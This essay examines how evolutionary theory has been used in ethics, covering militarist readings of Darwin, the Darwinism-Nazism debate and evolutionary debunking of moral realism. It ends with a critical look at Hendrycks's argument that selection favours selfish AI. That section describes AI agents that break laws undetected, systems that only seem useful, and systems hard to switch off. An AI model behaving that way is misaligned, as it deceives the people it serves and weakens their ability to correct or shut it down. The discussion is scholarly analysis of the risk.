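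Williams is right that the harm isn't random, since selection can build animals that are good at hurting others. We can call the results terrible, as we would a plague. But selection has no intentions, so "immoral" is the wrong word for it, and it also builds animals that help others.

The primatologist Frans de Waal attacked the view of human beings that he found in Huxley and Williams. In *Primates and Philosophers* (2006) he called it "veneer theory", because it makes morality a thin coating over a nasty nature. He objected that it can't explain where people get the wish to resist their own nature, and compared such people to piranhas that decide to become vegetarians. De Waal thought Darwin had a better account, because Darwin held that morality grew out of the social instincts. Lyons summarises de Waal's earlier evidence that chimpanzees make peace after fights, give special treatment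 to injured companions and punish those who break the group's rules.

This evidence counts heavily against the idea that moral feeling is an accident. It counts less against Huxley, who had traced conscience to family affection and sympathy. It also can't show that our inherited feelings are good guides. Chimpanzees at Ngogo groomed each other for years before some of them killed the others. De Waal thought that people go further than chimpanzees when they judge conduct from an impartial standpoint, and he did not claim that chimpanzees are moral in the full human sense. The philosopher Peter Singer, replying in the same book, suggested that this impartial part of morality might be something of a veneer.

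### The values each writer adds

"Combat the cosmic process" can't serve as a rule by itself, because selection favoured feeding infants, and nobody ought to combat that. If we always did the opposite of what selection favours, we would still be taking our values from nature. Huxley didn't intend this. He wanted to restrain greed and violence and to keep affection, and he judged them by their effects on other people. That standard doesn't come from selection, and people can hold it without having heard of Darwin. Huxley similarly thought that the Stoics' ethics might have been the same under any theory of how the world began.

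Kropotkin needs a reason to prefer the facts about cooperation. By his own account, ants that share food within the nest also fight terrible wars with other species, yet he admired the sharing and drew no moral from the wars. He could answer that mutual aid matters more in evolution. But he valued help because of what it does for those who need it, and he would hardly have told people to let their neighbours' houses burn if naturalists had shown that mutual aid mattered less.

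Kropotkin's facts are more useful for a question about means. He and Huxley both wanted people to live in peace, but disagreed about how much law and force that takes. If only the state prevents a war of each against all, Kropotkin's hope of doing without a state is a dangerous fantasy. Evidence that people readily help each other without orders makes that hope more realistic. The best place to look for such evidence is the later chapters of *Mutual Aid*, on villages and guilds, because cooperation among burying beetles doesn't show whether a town needs police.

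## War defended as a biological necessity, 1911–1947

Huxley and Kropotkin disagreed about nature, but both wanted peace. Other readers of Darwin took the struggle for existence as a reason to want war. One of the best known was the German general Friedrich von Bernhardi. He finished *Germany and the Next War* (1911) during a dispute with France over Morocco, when he thought his government was too reluctant to fight. His views were those of the Pan-German League, a pressure group of extreme nationalists, and he did not speak for the Kaiser's government or the general staff.

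### Bernhardi's argument

The book's first two chapters are called "The Right to Make War" and "The Duty to Make War". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In nature, all healthy development comes from struggle, in which the stronger survive and the weaker succumb.
2. Nations consist of individuals who struggle for possessions and power, so nations struggle for these things too.
3. Inside a state, the law keeps this struggle within bounds. No power stands above states, so when their aims clash, one of them must give way or they must fight.
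4. The nation with the greatest physical, mental and moral strength wins. The same qualities produce progress, so war advances mankind.
5. Healthy nations grow and need more land. Other people already live on almost all of it, so growing nations must conquer.
6. A state's highest moral duty is to increase its power.
7. When that requires a war, a statesman therefore has a duty to start one, at the most favourable moment.

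Bernhardi called war "a biological necessity of the first importance". In another book, excerpted as *The Inevitability of War* (1912), he wrote, "In selection lies the creative power of war." But the duty to fight comes from the sixth step, which he took from the historian Heinrich von Treitschke, not from any biologist.

The third step isn't biological either. Bernhardi admitted that "struggle and war are not identical" and that nations can compete peacefully. He thought they must sometimes fight because no court could enforce a judgment against a state. The lack of such a court is a political fact that people might change by agreement.

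He argued for the fourth step in a way that no evidence could contradict. If several weak nations combined and defeated a strong one, he wrote, the strong nation would recover and win in the end. The Boers of South Africa lost their war against Britain, but he counted that as a success because they had gained fame and national feeling. If defeat can be a sign of vitality, the result of a war can't show which side had more of it.

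Bernhardi also complained that Germans had become too fond of peace, and called arbitration between states an encroachment on "the natural laws of development". Mill's objection to following nature applies here, because if war were a law of nature, no treaty could encroach on it and Bernhardi would not have needed to write a book advocating it.

### A zoologist at German headquarters

The American biologist Vernon Kellogg heard a similar argument during the war. Kellogg, a Stanford professor and a pacifist, had gone to Europe to help feed civilians in occupied Belgium and northern France. For several months he lived at the headquarters of the German armies in the west, in a small town on the Meuse. One of the officers in his house was a zoology professor he had known since his studies in Leipzig. In *Headquarters Nights* (1917), Kellogg gives him the pseudonym "Professor von Flussen".

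Von Flussen accepted that helping is useful within a group, as in an ant colony. But he said that different kinds of ants fight, and the stronger destroy or enslave the weaker. He thought human groups must do the same, so that the group with the most advanced social organisation could impose it on the others or replace them. He saw the war as a test of which group that was, and thought a German defeat would prove that Germany had evolved along the wrong line.

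However, he didn't really accept war as the test. He also told Kellogg that if the Allies won, he would rather die than live in a world that so resisted natural law. Someone who accepted the test would have had to conclude from an Allied victory that Germany had been wrong about natural law.

Kellogg answered him much as Kropotkin had answered Huxley. Animals compete with other species, with members of their own species, and with cold, drought and storms, but they can often reduce these pressures by migrating, forming partnerships with another species, or helping each other. Kellogg thought mutual aid had done more than anything else to make humans so successful. He did not persuade von Flussen, and he came to believe that only force would stop men who thought this way.

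This account may not be fully reliable. Kellogg published it in September 1917, five months after the United States entered the war, and in it he explained why he had stopped being a pacifist. Theodore Roosevelt wrote a foreword calling for "overwhelming victory". Kellogg summarises the conversations in his own words, and because he disguised the speaker, readers could not easily check his summary.

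On the other hand, Kellogg knew German biology well, and he liked von Flussen, whom he describes as warm-hearted apart from his theory. Bernhardi had also published much the same theory before the war. It is therefore believable that an educated officer defended conquest this way. The memoir is much weaker evidence for Kellogg's claim that most German biologists shared von Flussen's view of selection. It also can't show that such ideas caused the war, since governments had fought over territory for thousands of years without them.

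### Mitchell on species and nations

Peter Chalmers Mitchell, a zoologist who ran the London Zoo, answered Bernhardi in lectures that he published as *Evolution and the War* (1915). He began by denying that natural selection was a scientific law, since biologists still disagreed about how much it explained. That reply is weaker now, because later work in genetics settled most of those doubts in Darwin's favour.

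Mitchell's second reply was that animals rarely struggle in the way Bernhardi supposed. The thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, disappeared from mainland Australia after the dingo arrived, but Mitchell knew of no evidence that dingoes had attacked it. Dingoes may instead have coped better with hunger or disease. Writers had also claimed that the fierce brown rat drove the gentle black rat out of Britain. Mitchell replied that the brown rat is suited to drains and fields, while the black rat climbs well and is suited to granaries, and that black rats were increasing in ports such as London.

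These cases show that one species can replace another without anything like a war. But Mitchell went too far when he said that the struggle for existence in no way resembles human warfare. The Ngogo chimpanzees killed their neighbours and then took their land, and colonies of some ants fight over territory.

His best reply was that nations, unlike species, are not united by common descent. He sorted Europeans into three "races" by head shape, colouring and height, a classification biologists have since abandoned, and found that political frontiers cut across all three. His argument doesn't depend on this classification, because a nation can include people of different ancestry, and close relatives can belong to different nations.

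Conquest also often fails to do what selection requires. When Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871, most of the inhabitants stayed. Germany gained land and taxpayers, but the transfer itself gave the Germans no extra descendants. Victory can even cost the winner a larger share of its people. In the First World War, France lost about 1.4 million soldiers out of 40 million people, or 3.5 percent, while Germany lost about 2 million out of 67 million, or 3 percent. (Group selection needs groups that replace one another, as they do in the simulations of Choi and Bowles.)

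Mitchell thought that nations differ mainly in what they teach each new generation. Whatever abilities John Milton inherited, he could not have written *Paradise Lost* without the English language, the Bible and the poets he had read. An army that imposes its language and schools on a defeated people may change them greatly, but it does so through teaching, which doesn't require one people to leave more descendants than the other.

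Mitchell had once used the analogy he was attacking. In an unsigned article of 1896, he had compared nations to species and predicted a racial struggle between Britain and Germany, in which "one or the other will go". He reprinted part of it in 1915 and still thought it correct if material interests decided what nations did. The article shows that the biological case for war was not only German. Crook (1989), in *Peter Chalmers Mitchell and antiwar evolutionism in Britain during the Great War*, remembers him as an early critic of loose comparisons between animals and people.

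### The claim that war kills the fittest

Other opponents of war argued that it makes a population weaker. Darwin had pointed out that conscription takes the healthiest young men, exposes them to early death and delays their marriages, while men with poor constitutions stay at home and have children. The American biologist David Starr Jordan developed the argument in 1907, and the eugenist Caleb Saleeby called this reversed selection "the longest price of war".

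Mitchell reported some evidence from France, where men conceived during the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 came up for military service about twenty years later. In parts of Hérault, in the south, the proportion rejected as too short rose from 6 to 16 percent. But men conceived just after the war, when the soldiers had come home, were above average in physique. Mitchell doubted that the war had changed the inherited stock, since hunger and hardship could have stunted the wartime children. The quick recovery also counts against lasting damage.

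"Fittest" here means strong, healthy or brave, not fit in the biologist's sense. The opponents of war wanted the admirable men to be the ones who left descendants.

This is a fair reply to Bernhardi on his own terms, because a war that removes the strong doesn't produce the healthy nation he promised. But anyone who makes it the main objection to war has accepted his standard, that good is measured by breeding success among the right people. If an army sent to the front only men its doctors had judged unfit, and 100,000 of them died, the war would have improved the nation by this standard. Most people who oppose war would think those deaths just as bad as the deaths of 100,000 athletes.

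### Keith's two codes

The Scottish anatomist Arthur Keith once came close to Bernhardi's view. According to *Time*, he told an audience at Aberdeen University that nature keeps the "human orchard healthy by pruning" and that war is her "pruning hook". During the Second World War he worked out a more careful theory, which he published in Britain as *Essays on Human Evolution* (1946) and in the United States as *Evolution and Ethics* (1947).

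Keith believed that our ancestors evolved in small tribes, each with a slightly different assortment of genes. For those genes to have their full effect, he thought, a tribe had to hold together and avoid mixing with its neighbours for many generations. Selection therefore favoured two opposite codes of behaviour, one of loyalty and help inside the tribe and one of hostility to those outside it.

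He used this theory against the embryologist C. H. Waddington, who had proposed in 1941 that conduct is good if it advances evolution. Keith replied that evolution had produced the second code as well as the first, and that the second was "cruel, merciless, and completely immoral". He thought Nazi Germany was applying both codes to a modern nation. He considered German policy both sound evolutionary practice and a moral outrage, and concluded that evolution could not be the basis of ethics.

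A reviewer for The Spectator (1948) wrote that Keith's theory offered an "explanation or justification" of the dual code. Keith explained the code but did not justify it, though he made the two easy to confuse by calling hostility to other tribes "good from an evolutionary point of view".

The explanation is also doubtful. It depends on group selection among tribes that rarely mixed, whereas hunter-gatherer groups, as Wrangham pointed out, take in many newcomers. (The reviewer's list of early humans who lived in such tribes includes Piltdown Man, a forgery that Keith had championed and that scientists exposed in 1953.)

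Keith was also too ready to treat the Nazis as evolutionists. They murdered German Jews and disabled Germans, many of whom had been their killers' neighbours and some of whom had fought for Germany in the previous war. The Nazis, not an inherited code, defined these people as outsiders, using a racial theory that most of the victims' neighbours had to learn from books, speeches and laws.

### The dispute over Darwinism and Nazi ideology

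Historians still argue about how much that racial theory owed to Darwin. Richard Weikart has written two books that trace a line from Darwinism to Hitler. He defends them in *Was Hitler Influenced by Darwinism?* against Robert J. Richards, a historian of science who answers no to the question in his title, *Was Hitler a Darwinian?*

Richards's best evidence concerns the sources of Hitler's racism, which he and Wilson trace to the composer Richard Wagner and two race theorists, Arthur de Gobineau and Houston Stewart Chamberlain. Gobineau published before the *Origin*, and Chamberlain rejected Darwin's theory. Their main concern was racial purity, which Darwin's theory does not require. In 1942 Hitler doubted that humans could have developed from an apelike state. He also wrote in *Mein Kampf* that a fox is always a fox and a goose a goose, which sounds like a belief in fixed types.

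Weikart replies that the doubt of 1942 is the only one on record, and that Hitler accepted human evolution both before and after it. In 1927 Hitler told pacifists that if their ancestors had not fought, "today you would be an animal". His unpublished second book opens with an argument like Darwin's, that living things multiply without limit in a limited space, so they must struggle, and that this struggle makes evolution possible. Weikart reads the remark about the fox as a claim that species do not interbreed, because the same passage describes nature improving living things over hundreds of thousands of years.

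He also has strong evidence about Nazi institutions. The official biology curriculum of 1938 required teachers to cover Darwinism and the origin of humans, and SS training material taught human evolution. Richards cites anti-Darwinian articles from a journal of the period, but according to Weikart, these articles disputed Darwin's mechanism but accepted that humans had evolved.

Weikart has the better case on whether Hitler and his officials used evolutionary ideas, but Richards is more persuasive about what those ideas can explain. Weikart agrees that Gobineau influenced Hitler, and hatred of Jews was centuries older than Darwin. A theory of struggle also doesn't determine who the enemy is. A review in Times Higher Education, also headed *Was Hitler a Darwinian?*, takes a sensible middle position, that the Nazis borrowed Darwinian-style ideas such as the survival of the fittest without having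 a coherent theory of evolution.

The dispute is bitter partly because of the moral Weikart draws. History News Network notes that he is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, and quotes him as saying that if everything is a purposeless product of chance, "I don't think you have any grounds to criticize Hitler." But the grounds are that Hitler made millions of people suffer and die, which is true however our species began. Weikart condemns the conclusion Bernhardi drew from evolution, but shares his assumption that our origins decide whether we have reason to object to killing.

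### The duty to fight

Even if Bernhardi had been right that wars replace weaker peoples with stronger ones, the duty to fight that he asserted would still depend on the premise that a state ought above all to increase its power. That premise would apply equally to Germany, France and Russia, so every state would have a duty to defeat the others. Bernhardi accepted something close to this when he wrote that no nation's conception of right is better than another's. The premise therefore gives nobody outside Germany a reason to welcome a German victory.

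The premise is also weak without the biology. Most people agree that a state should protect its citizens, but that is a reason to defend them, not to send them to conquer land. Bernhardi needed a further reason, and he claimed that citizens become "stunted" when their state stops expanding. His evidence was "the pitiable existence of all small States". One of them was Denmark, which had lost about a third of its land after a war with Prussia and Austria in 1864, but by the time he wrote, the average Dane was about as well off as the average German.

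## Wilson's biological ethics and the evolutionary case against moral knowledge

Bernhardi tried to derive people's duties from evolution. Forty years earlier, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin had raised the more unsettling possibility that evolution shapes what people feel their duties to be. If people were raised in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

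Worker honeybees drive the males out before winter. By then the males have almost no chance of mating and would only eat stored honey, so under Hamilton's rule feeding them brings almost no benefit. Darwin thought a bee with human intelligence would have a conscience, because it would feel its stronger and weaker instincts conflict and would regret following the wrong one. But that conscience would approve of killings that humans condemn.

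Some writers after Darwin have come close to concluding that human morality is a mistake, though he did not. They use an evolutionary debunking argument, which holds that moral beliefs lose their justification because selection, and not moral truth, explains why we hold them. The argument is usually directed at moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them.

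### Wilson's proposal

The entomologist E. O. Wilson, who decades later joined the attack on inclusive fitness, suggested in *Sociobiology* (1975) that the time might have come to take ethics "temporarily from the hands of the philosophers" and make it a branch of biology. He complained that philosophers consulted their moral intuitions without asking how the emotional centres of the brain had evolved to produce them. Kaufman (2013) notes that Wilson was still making a similar proposal in 2012.

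In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and Wilson (1986) argued that people inherit "epigenetic rules", biases in mental development that make some ideas easier to adopt than others. Their clearest example is a study of the Dani people of New Guinea, who had very few colour words. Researchers taught one group invented words for colours centred on blue, green, yellow and red, and another group invented words for colours away from those centres. The first group learned about twice as fast.

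Ruse and Wilson's moral example is incest between brothers and sisters. Children who live closely together until about the age of six rarely feel strong sexual attraction to each other as adults. The same is true of unrelated children who grow up together, as in Israeli kibbutzim. They infer that selection favoured this inhibition because inbred children more often fall ill or die young, and that incest taboos grew out of this inhibition.

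From such cases they concluded that people function better when they are "deceived by their genes" into believing in an objective morality that binds everyone. Ruse (2009), in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, repeats a line the two wrote in 1985 calling ethics "an illusion put in place by natural selection". They meant that right and wrong only seem to exist outside human nature, not that kind people are pretending.

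If people cooperate better when they are deceived about morality, it seems unwise to tell them the truth. Ruse and Wilson expected moral feeling to keep its power once people understood it, just as a straight stick still looks bent in water to someone who knows about refraction. But that person no longer acts as if the stick were bent. Someone who came to see the duty to keep a burdensome promise as an illusion might likewise stop keeping it, and only psychologists could find out how often that happens.

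### Kitcher's four claims

The philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out in the early 1990s, in *Four Ways of "Biologicizing" Ethics*, that Wilson had run several projects together. Biology might:

1. explain how people came to have moral feelings and rules;
2. supply facts that lead to new conclusions when we combine them with moral principles we already hold;
3. settle what morality is, including whether there are any moral truths;
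4. supply new basic principles.

Kitcher accepted the first two in principle and thought Wilson had failed to establish the others.

The work on incest is a respectable start on explaining morality. It leaves much for historians and anthropologists to explain, since many societies also forbid marriage between in-laws who did not grow up together. It also doesn't settle which acts are wrong. Two unrelated adults from the same kibbutz may feel no attraction to each other, but hardly anyone thinks it would be immoral for them to marry.

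Biology can inform ethics too. Ruse and Wilson suggest that selection equipped people mainly for short-term problems, such as saving a child in danger, and less for long-term ones, such as cutting down a forest, which may support one generation and starve the next ten. Anyone who already cares about later generations can use this to guard against their own short-sightedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* recommends this kind of cooperation between the two fields and advises against "taking morality out of the hands of philosophers".

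Wilson tried to derive new principles in *On Human Nature* (1978), where he proposed the survival of the human gene pool as a cardinal value. He reasoned that sexual reproduction soon scatters a person's genes through the population. Ten generations back, a family tree has 1,024 places for ancestors, so each ancestor contributes about 0.1% of a living person's DNA on average. Wilson therefore thought it made little sense to favour one's own line over the species.

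The biology is right, but the argument adds the premise that people should care what becomes of their genes. Those who don't care about their own genes have no reason to care about the gene pool. Most people who want humanity to survive want it for the sake of those who will live. Wilson also valued diversity in the gene pool, and a government could serve both values by forcing women from small, isolated populations to have children. He would have objected, because his third value was universal human rights, but a gene pool gives no grounds for that objection.

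Explaining morality away is the hardest of the four projects to dismiss, and Kitcher later moved closer to it. In *Biology and ethics*, he gives a history of morality in which moral truth plays no part. He thinks this history supports the view that moral judgements express attitudes rather than report facts.

### The debunking argument

Ruse and Wilson argued that evolution makes objective morality redundant, because we would think about right and wrong as we do even if no such morality existed. They concluded that none exists, which doesn't follow. A clock that stopped at ten past three shows that time whether or not it is correct. Learning that the clock has stopped is a reason not to rely on it, but doesn't prove that the time isn't ten past three.

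A more careful argument concludes only that we lack justification:

1. Selection strongly influenced which moral beliefs people hold.
2. It favoured those beliefs because of their effects on reproduction, and would have done so whether or not they were true.
3. Someone who learns this about a belief, and has no independent evidence for it, is no longer justified in holding it.
4. We have no independent evidence for our moral beliefs.
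5. We are therefore not justified in holding them.

The philosopher Richard Joyce defended an argument of this kind in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. If you found out that someone had slipped you this pill, you should stop trusting your belief, even though it is true, until you check a history book.

In Joyce's account, the pill corresponds to the moral sense as a whole. Selection gave people the idea that some acts are forbidden regardless of what they want. A person who thinks cheating is forbidden resists temptation more reliably than one who weighs the advantages each time, and so keeps the trust of useful partners. This explanation works whether or not anything really is forbidden. Joyce concluded that we should suspend our moral beliefs unless we can find separate evidence for them.

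The second premise has to be stronger than the claim that moral beliefs were useful. Selection presumably favoured simple arithmetic as well, but arithmetic was useful because it was true. In Joyce's example, three lions are chasing you and two give up, and the third will eat you if you miscount and slow down.

The first premise is open to doubt on biological grounds. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* argues that the evolutionary hypotheses of Joyce and of Sharon Street, the other leading debunker, are less plausible than philosophers have assumed. If people get most of their morality from parents, laws and arguments, selection explains less of it. Debunkers would then have to show that these influences, like selection, shape moral beliefs independently of moral truth, which is harder to show for arguments than for instincts.

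### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, claims only that selection influenced our values indirectly. A bird feels a pull towards feeding its chicks, and a chimpanzee towards returning a favour. Humans inherited tendencies like these and built moral judgements on them. As evidence, Street points to beliefs that people hold almost everywhere, such as that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, or that one kindness deserves another. People could in principle have believed the opposite, or that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. She suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that circumstances demanded killing another man's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

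Realists therefore have to say how selection is related to moral truth. If they answer that there is no relation, then relying on our moral beliefs is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. It might arrive, but only by luck. If morality consisted of 20 separate yes-or-no questions, and selection had fixed our answers independently of the truth, the chance that we had at least 15 right would be about 2 percent.

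Realists can answer instead that selection favoured ancestors who perceived moral truths. Street treats this "tracking account" as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one, the "adaptive link account", on which moral judgements helped our ancestors because they linked situations to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who judged that they should feed their children fed them, so more of their children survived. Adding that the judgement was true explains nothing further, because failing to perceive a moral truth does not put an animal in physical danger the way overlooking a predator does.

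The tracking account also has trouble explaining moral mistakes. People tend to think outsiders deserve less than members of their own group. The adaptive link account can explain this, since help given within the group more often went to relatives or to people who would return it. Realists who reject this prejudice can't say it evolved because it was true.

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to tracking fail. Tracking looks most promising if goodness is a natural property, such as meeting people's needs. An ancestor could benefit from noticing a hungry child as surely as from noticing a leopard. Street replies that the problem recurs, because to learn that goodness is this property rather than another, we have to consult our moral judgements, which selection shaped. Her reply is strong, because the ancestor could have benefited just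 by noticing hunger and wanting to relieve it, without knowing what goodness is.

Street and Joyce draw different conclusions. Street thinks we can have moral knowledge if we give up realism. On the view she prefers, what is valuable for a person depends on which of their judgements would survive if they tested all their values against each other and against the facts. Selection supplied many of the values we start with, so it is no coincidence that we evolved to think broken bones are bad and that they are bad. People can still be wrong about outsiders, for instance, if their prejudice would not survive the test. But intelligent bees who still approved of killing their brothers after long reflection would not be mistaken, and neither would a perfectly consistent torturer. Street has accepted this consequence in later work, but many philosophers think it is a good reason to look harder for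 a defence of realism.

### The goodness of survival

The philosopher David Enoch offered such a defence in 2010. He suggested that a third factor connects selection with moral truth, although neither one influences the other:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection favoured beliefs that led people to do what helped them survive.
3. So selection led people to approve of things that, in general, really are good.

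If survival is good, then we should feed children, avoid poison and help injured friends, all for the same reason. We therefore need one piece of luck instead of 15.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues similarly from the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. He considers what follows if the claim is true and if it is false, and concludes that Street's dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about in either case.

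Street disputes that pain is the kind of fact realists need. After taking certain drugs, some patients report having the same sensation as before but no longer minding it. She argues that a sensation that nobody minds isn't bad in itself, so the badness of pain depends on the sufferer's attitude. Realists can accept this by counting the dislike as part of the pain, and still hold that it is bad for a creature to feel something it hates, whatever anyone believes about it.

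Enoch's first step is easier to challenge, because selection would have led us to believe that survival is good even if that belief were false. Realists answer that we also have to use our eyes to check our eyesight. The comparison is fair up to a point, but Darwin's bees could defend themselves in the same way. They could say that the survival of the hive is good, that selection led them to approve of whatever helps the hive survive, and that they are therefore reliable judges of whether to kill their brothers. Since the argument works equally well for the bees and for us, it can't show which of us is right. It does show that realism is consistent with evolution, which Street had denied.

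Enoch's argument also requires selection to favour things that are good on the whole. But selection favours reproduction, sometimes at terrible cost to others. A male langur that kills infants, for example, helps his own offspring at the expense of another male's. The third factor therefore supports our concern for our own children much better than our concern for strangers.

### Can reflection correct evolved beliefs?

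People have reasoned about ethics for thousands of years and have given up many beliefs that came easily to them, so reflection might seem able to correct for the influence of selection. Street replies that moral reflection has nothing like the compass a sailor uses to correct for the wind. We test some moral judgements by others, and if selection distorted them all, the judgements we use as tests are distorted too.

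Street is right that reflection has to start from judgments we already hold. But selection may have distorted our tools for reflection less than she supposes. Besides moral intuitions, we use logic, facts about other people's lives and a general ability to spot arbitrary distinctions. Selection didn't favour these abilities for the sake of ethics, just as it didn't favour the ability to do astrophysics. Street objects that astrophysics extends abilities that were already good at discovering facts about the physical world, whereas realists have to show that our abilities were already good at discovering moral truths. Consistency alone can't show this, since the bees could be consistent too. Reflection can correct particular errors, but it has not answered the doubt about the judgments we started from.

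### Mathematics and reasons for belief

Some philosophers reply that the debunking argument would also undermine mathematical knowledge. Justin Clarke-Doane argued in 2012 that arithmetic is not exempt, despite Joyce's example of the lions. Our ancestors had to be right about how many lions there were to escape, but their success didn't depend on numbers existing as abstract objects. Evolution supports the belief of mathematical realists who think such objects exist no better than it supports a moral realist's belief in moral facts. Anyone who still trusts mathematics needs to explain why ethics is different.

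*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a second version of the reply, the common objection that if Street's argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it also defeats realism about reasons for belief. Many people can accept that our reasons for action depend on our attitudes, but it is much stranger to say that a footprint is evidence of a bear only because of our attitudes. The argument might even defeat itself, since it implies that we have good reason to change our beliefs.

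Street avoids the charge of inconsistency because she is willing to extend her view to reasons for belief. Joyce can say that selection favoured good methods of forming beliefs, because an animal that ignores evidence of bears is less likely to survive. That explains why our methods are reliable, and a debunker needs only reliable methods to argue that moral beliefs lack support. The charge of self-defeat therefore looks weaker than the problem about mathematics.

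### How could a debunker know that we are mistaken?

Katia Vavova has argued that the debunker needs moral assumptions, because we can't show that selection probably led us away from the moral truth without some idea of what that truth is. If we may use our moral beliefs, such as that pain is bad and that children need care, we can conclude that selection led us fairly close to the truth, but if we have to set them all aside, we have nothing to compare the beliefs it gave us with.

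Street can answer that we don't need to know where Bermuda is to doubt that a drifting boat will reach it. But that doubt relies on knowing that the sea is large and the island small. In the example of the 20 questions, the figure of 2 percent depends on giving each answer an even chance of being true. Someone who has put aside every moral belief has no basis for choosing that chance or any other.

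Sinclair (2018), in *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, also thinks it is reasonable to make some assumptions about moral truth. A debunker then has to show that these assumptions are unreasonable without relying on an objection that would undermine moral knowledge even if we had never heard of evolution. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to debunk all of morality at once, but it does not show that our moral beliefs are true.

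Some philosophers argue from accident instead. Whales have flat tails because they descend from four-legged land animals, while fish have upright ones, and neither is the correct tail for swimming. If our deepest moral convictions reflect similar accidents of ancestry, it is hard to be confident that ours are the right ones. Ruse (2020), in *Building blocks of morality*, uses Darwin's bees to make much the same point, and admits that it leaves ethics relative. The argument is persuasive about details, such as exactly how much we owe to cousins, but less so about suffering, which any creature that can suffer has reason to dislike.

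### Singer and de Lazari-Radek on partiality

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use debunking against some moral beliefs to defend others. In a 2012 article and their 2014 book, *The Point of View of the Universe*, they start from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that one person's good matters no more, from an impartial standpoint, than anyone else's.

Suppose a mother can spend money either on a holiday for her daughter or on treatment that would save a stranger's child. Most people feel that she may choose the holiday. Selection easily explains this feeling, since parents who favoured their own children left more descendants. It less easily explains the belief that the stranger's child matters just as much, because acting on that belief diverts resources from relatives to people who will never repay them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that we should distrust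 the feeling and keep the principle, which they think we know by reason. For them to accept a principle that selection can't explain, it must also seem self-evident after careful reflection, and other careful thinkers must agree.

Impartiality may have other explanations that don't involve its truth. People who have to defend their conduct in public do better with reasons that others can share, and religions that preached concern for everyone could recruit from every nation.

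Guy Kahane raises a deeper problem, which is that the principle requires us to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what a person's good is. If it consists of pleasure and freedom from pain, natural selection explains our valuing those at least as well as it explains our favouring our children. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that people in agony know directly that it is bad. That is plausible, but then some beliefs can be justified even if evolution explains them, and defenders of parental duty may say the same of their belief.

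They have a good case. The evolutionary explanation removes the support that a feeling gave to parental duty, but that duty has other grounds, such as a child's dependence on the people who brought it into the world. Those grounds may not justify the holiday when another child's life is at stake. Hostility to outsiders is easier to argue against, because it often has little support apart from the feeling.

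### Selection's values are no safer

The debunking argument does not show that the sensible course is to look after oneself and one's family. Street lists beliefs that selection would have given us whether or not they were true. The first is that one's own survival is a reason to act, and the second concerns special concern for relatives. If the argument undermines the duty to help a stranger, it undermines these beliefs too. It also does not supply the missing premise that we ought to spread our genes, and someone who stops believing that cruelty is wrong because evolution explains the belief does not thereby gain a reason to be cruel.

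## Whether selection will make AI systems selfish

Evolution shaped what people care about by acting on their genes. AI systems have no genes, but developers copy some systems and abandon others, so selection might shape what these systems come to want. The idea is almost as old as the *Origin*. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world", though he thought they might treat us kindly because they would depend on us. (Whether anyone should welcome such machines, as the philosopher Nick Land does, is a separate matter.)

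### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known modern version comes from Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and argues roughly as follows:

1. AI systems vary, because different developers build them and customers adapt them to different jobs.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, data and designs.
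3. Some systems spread further than others, because companies adopt what works and drop the rest.
4. These are Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection acts on AI systems.
5. Companies and armies compete so hard that selection, more than anyone's good intentions, will decide which traits last.
6. Selection usually favours selfish traits.
7. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

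Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells them not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so they do better whenever an undetected crime would help them. If customers copy these agents 5 percent more often than the first company's in each round of development, their share rises from 1 percent to half in about 94 rounds. That would take less than two years with weekly updates, compared with almost 1,900 years in a species with 20-year generations.

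Hendrycks expects other unwelcome traits to spread in the same way. A system that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. A system built into a company's daily operations is harder to switch off, so it will tend to last longer, even if nobody designed it to resist removal.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" much as Dawkins does, for behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whatever the system intends. He counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a job and leaves people out of work, even if it has no idea what a human is. The power loom would also be selfish by that standard. This broad definition makes the sixth step easier to defend but the conclusion less alarming, because a system can be selfish in this sense without wanting to survive or gain power.

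Hendrycks also argues that the mechanisms behind animal cooperation would not protect us. Reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer, and very capable AI systems might have very little need for people. Kin selection would lead AI systems to favour each other, since we are not their relatives. (He states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round, but the error doesn't change the result when relatedness is near zero.) Groups of only AI systems would outcompete mixed groups if humans slowed the mixed groups down.

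These are good reasons not to count on AI systems being kind. But their zero relatedness to people removes one reason to help them; it isn't a reason to harm them. A selfish system would harm people only where it gained something by doing so, such as electricity or freedom from interference.

### Domesticated machines

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. They point out that dog breeding meets the conditions too, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet people often killed dogs that attacked them, or kept those dogs from breeding, so selection made many breeds gentle and obedient.

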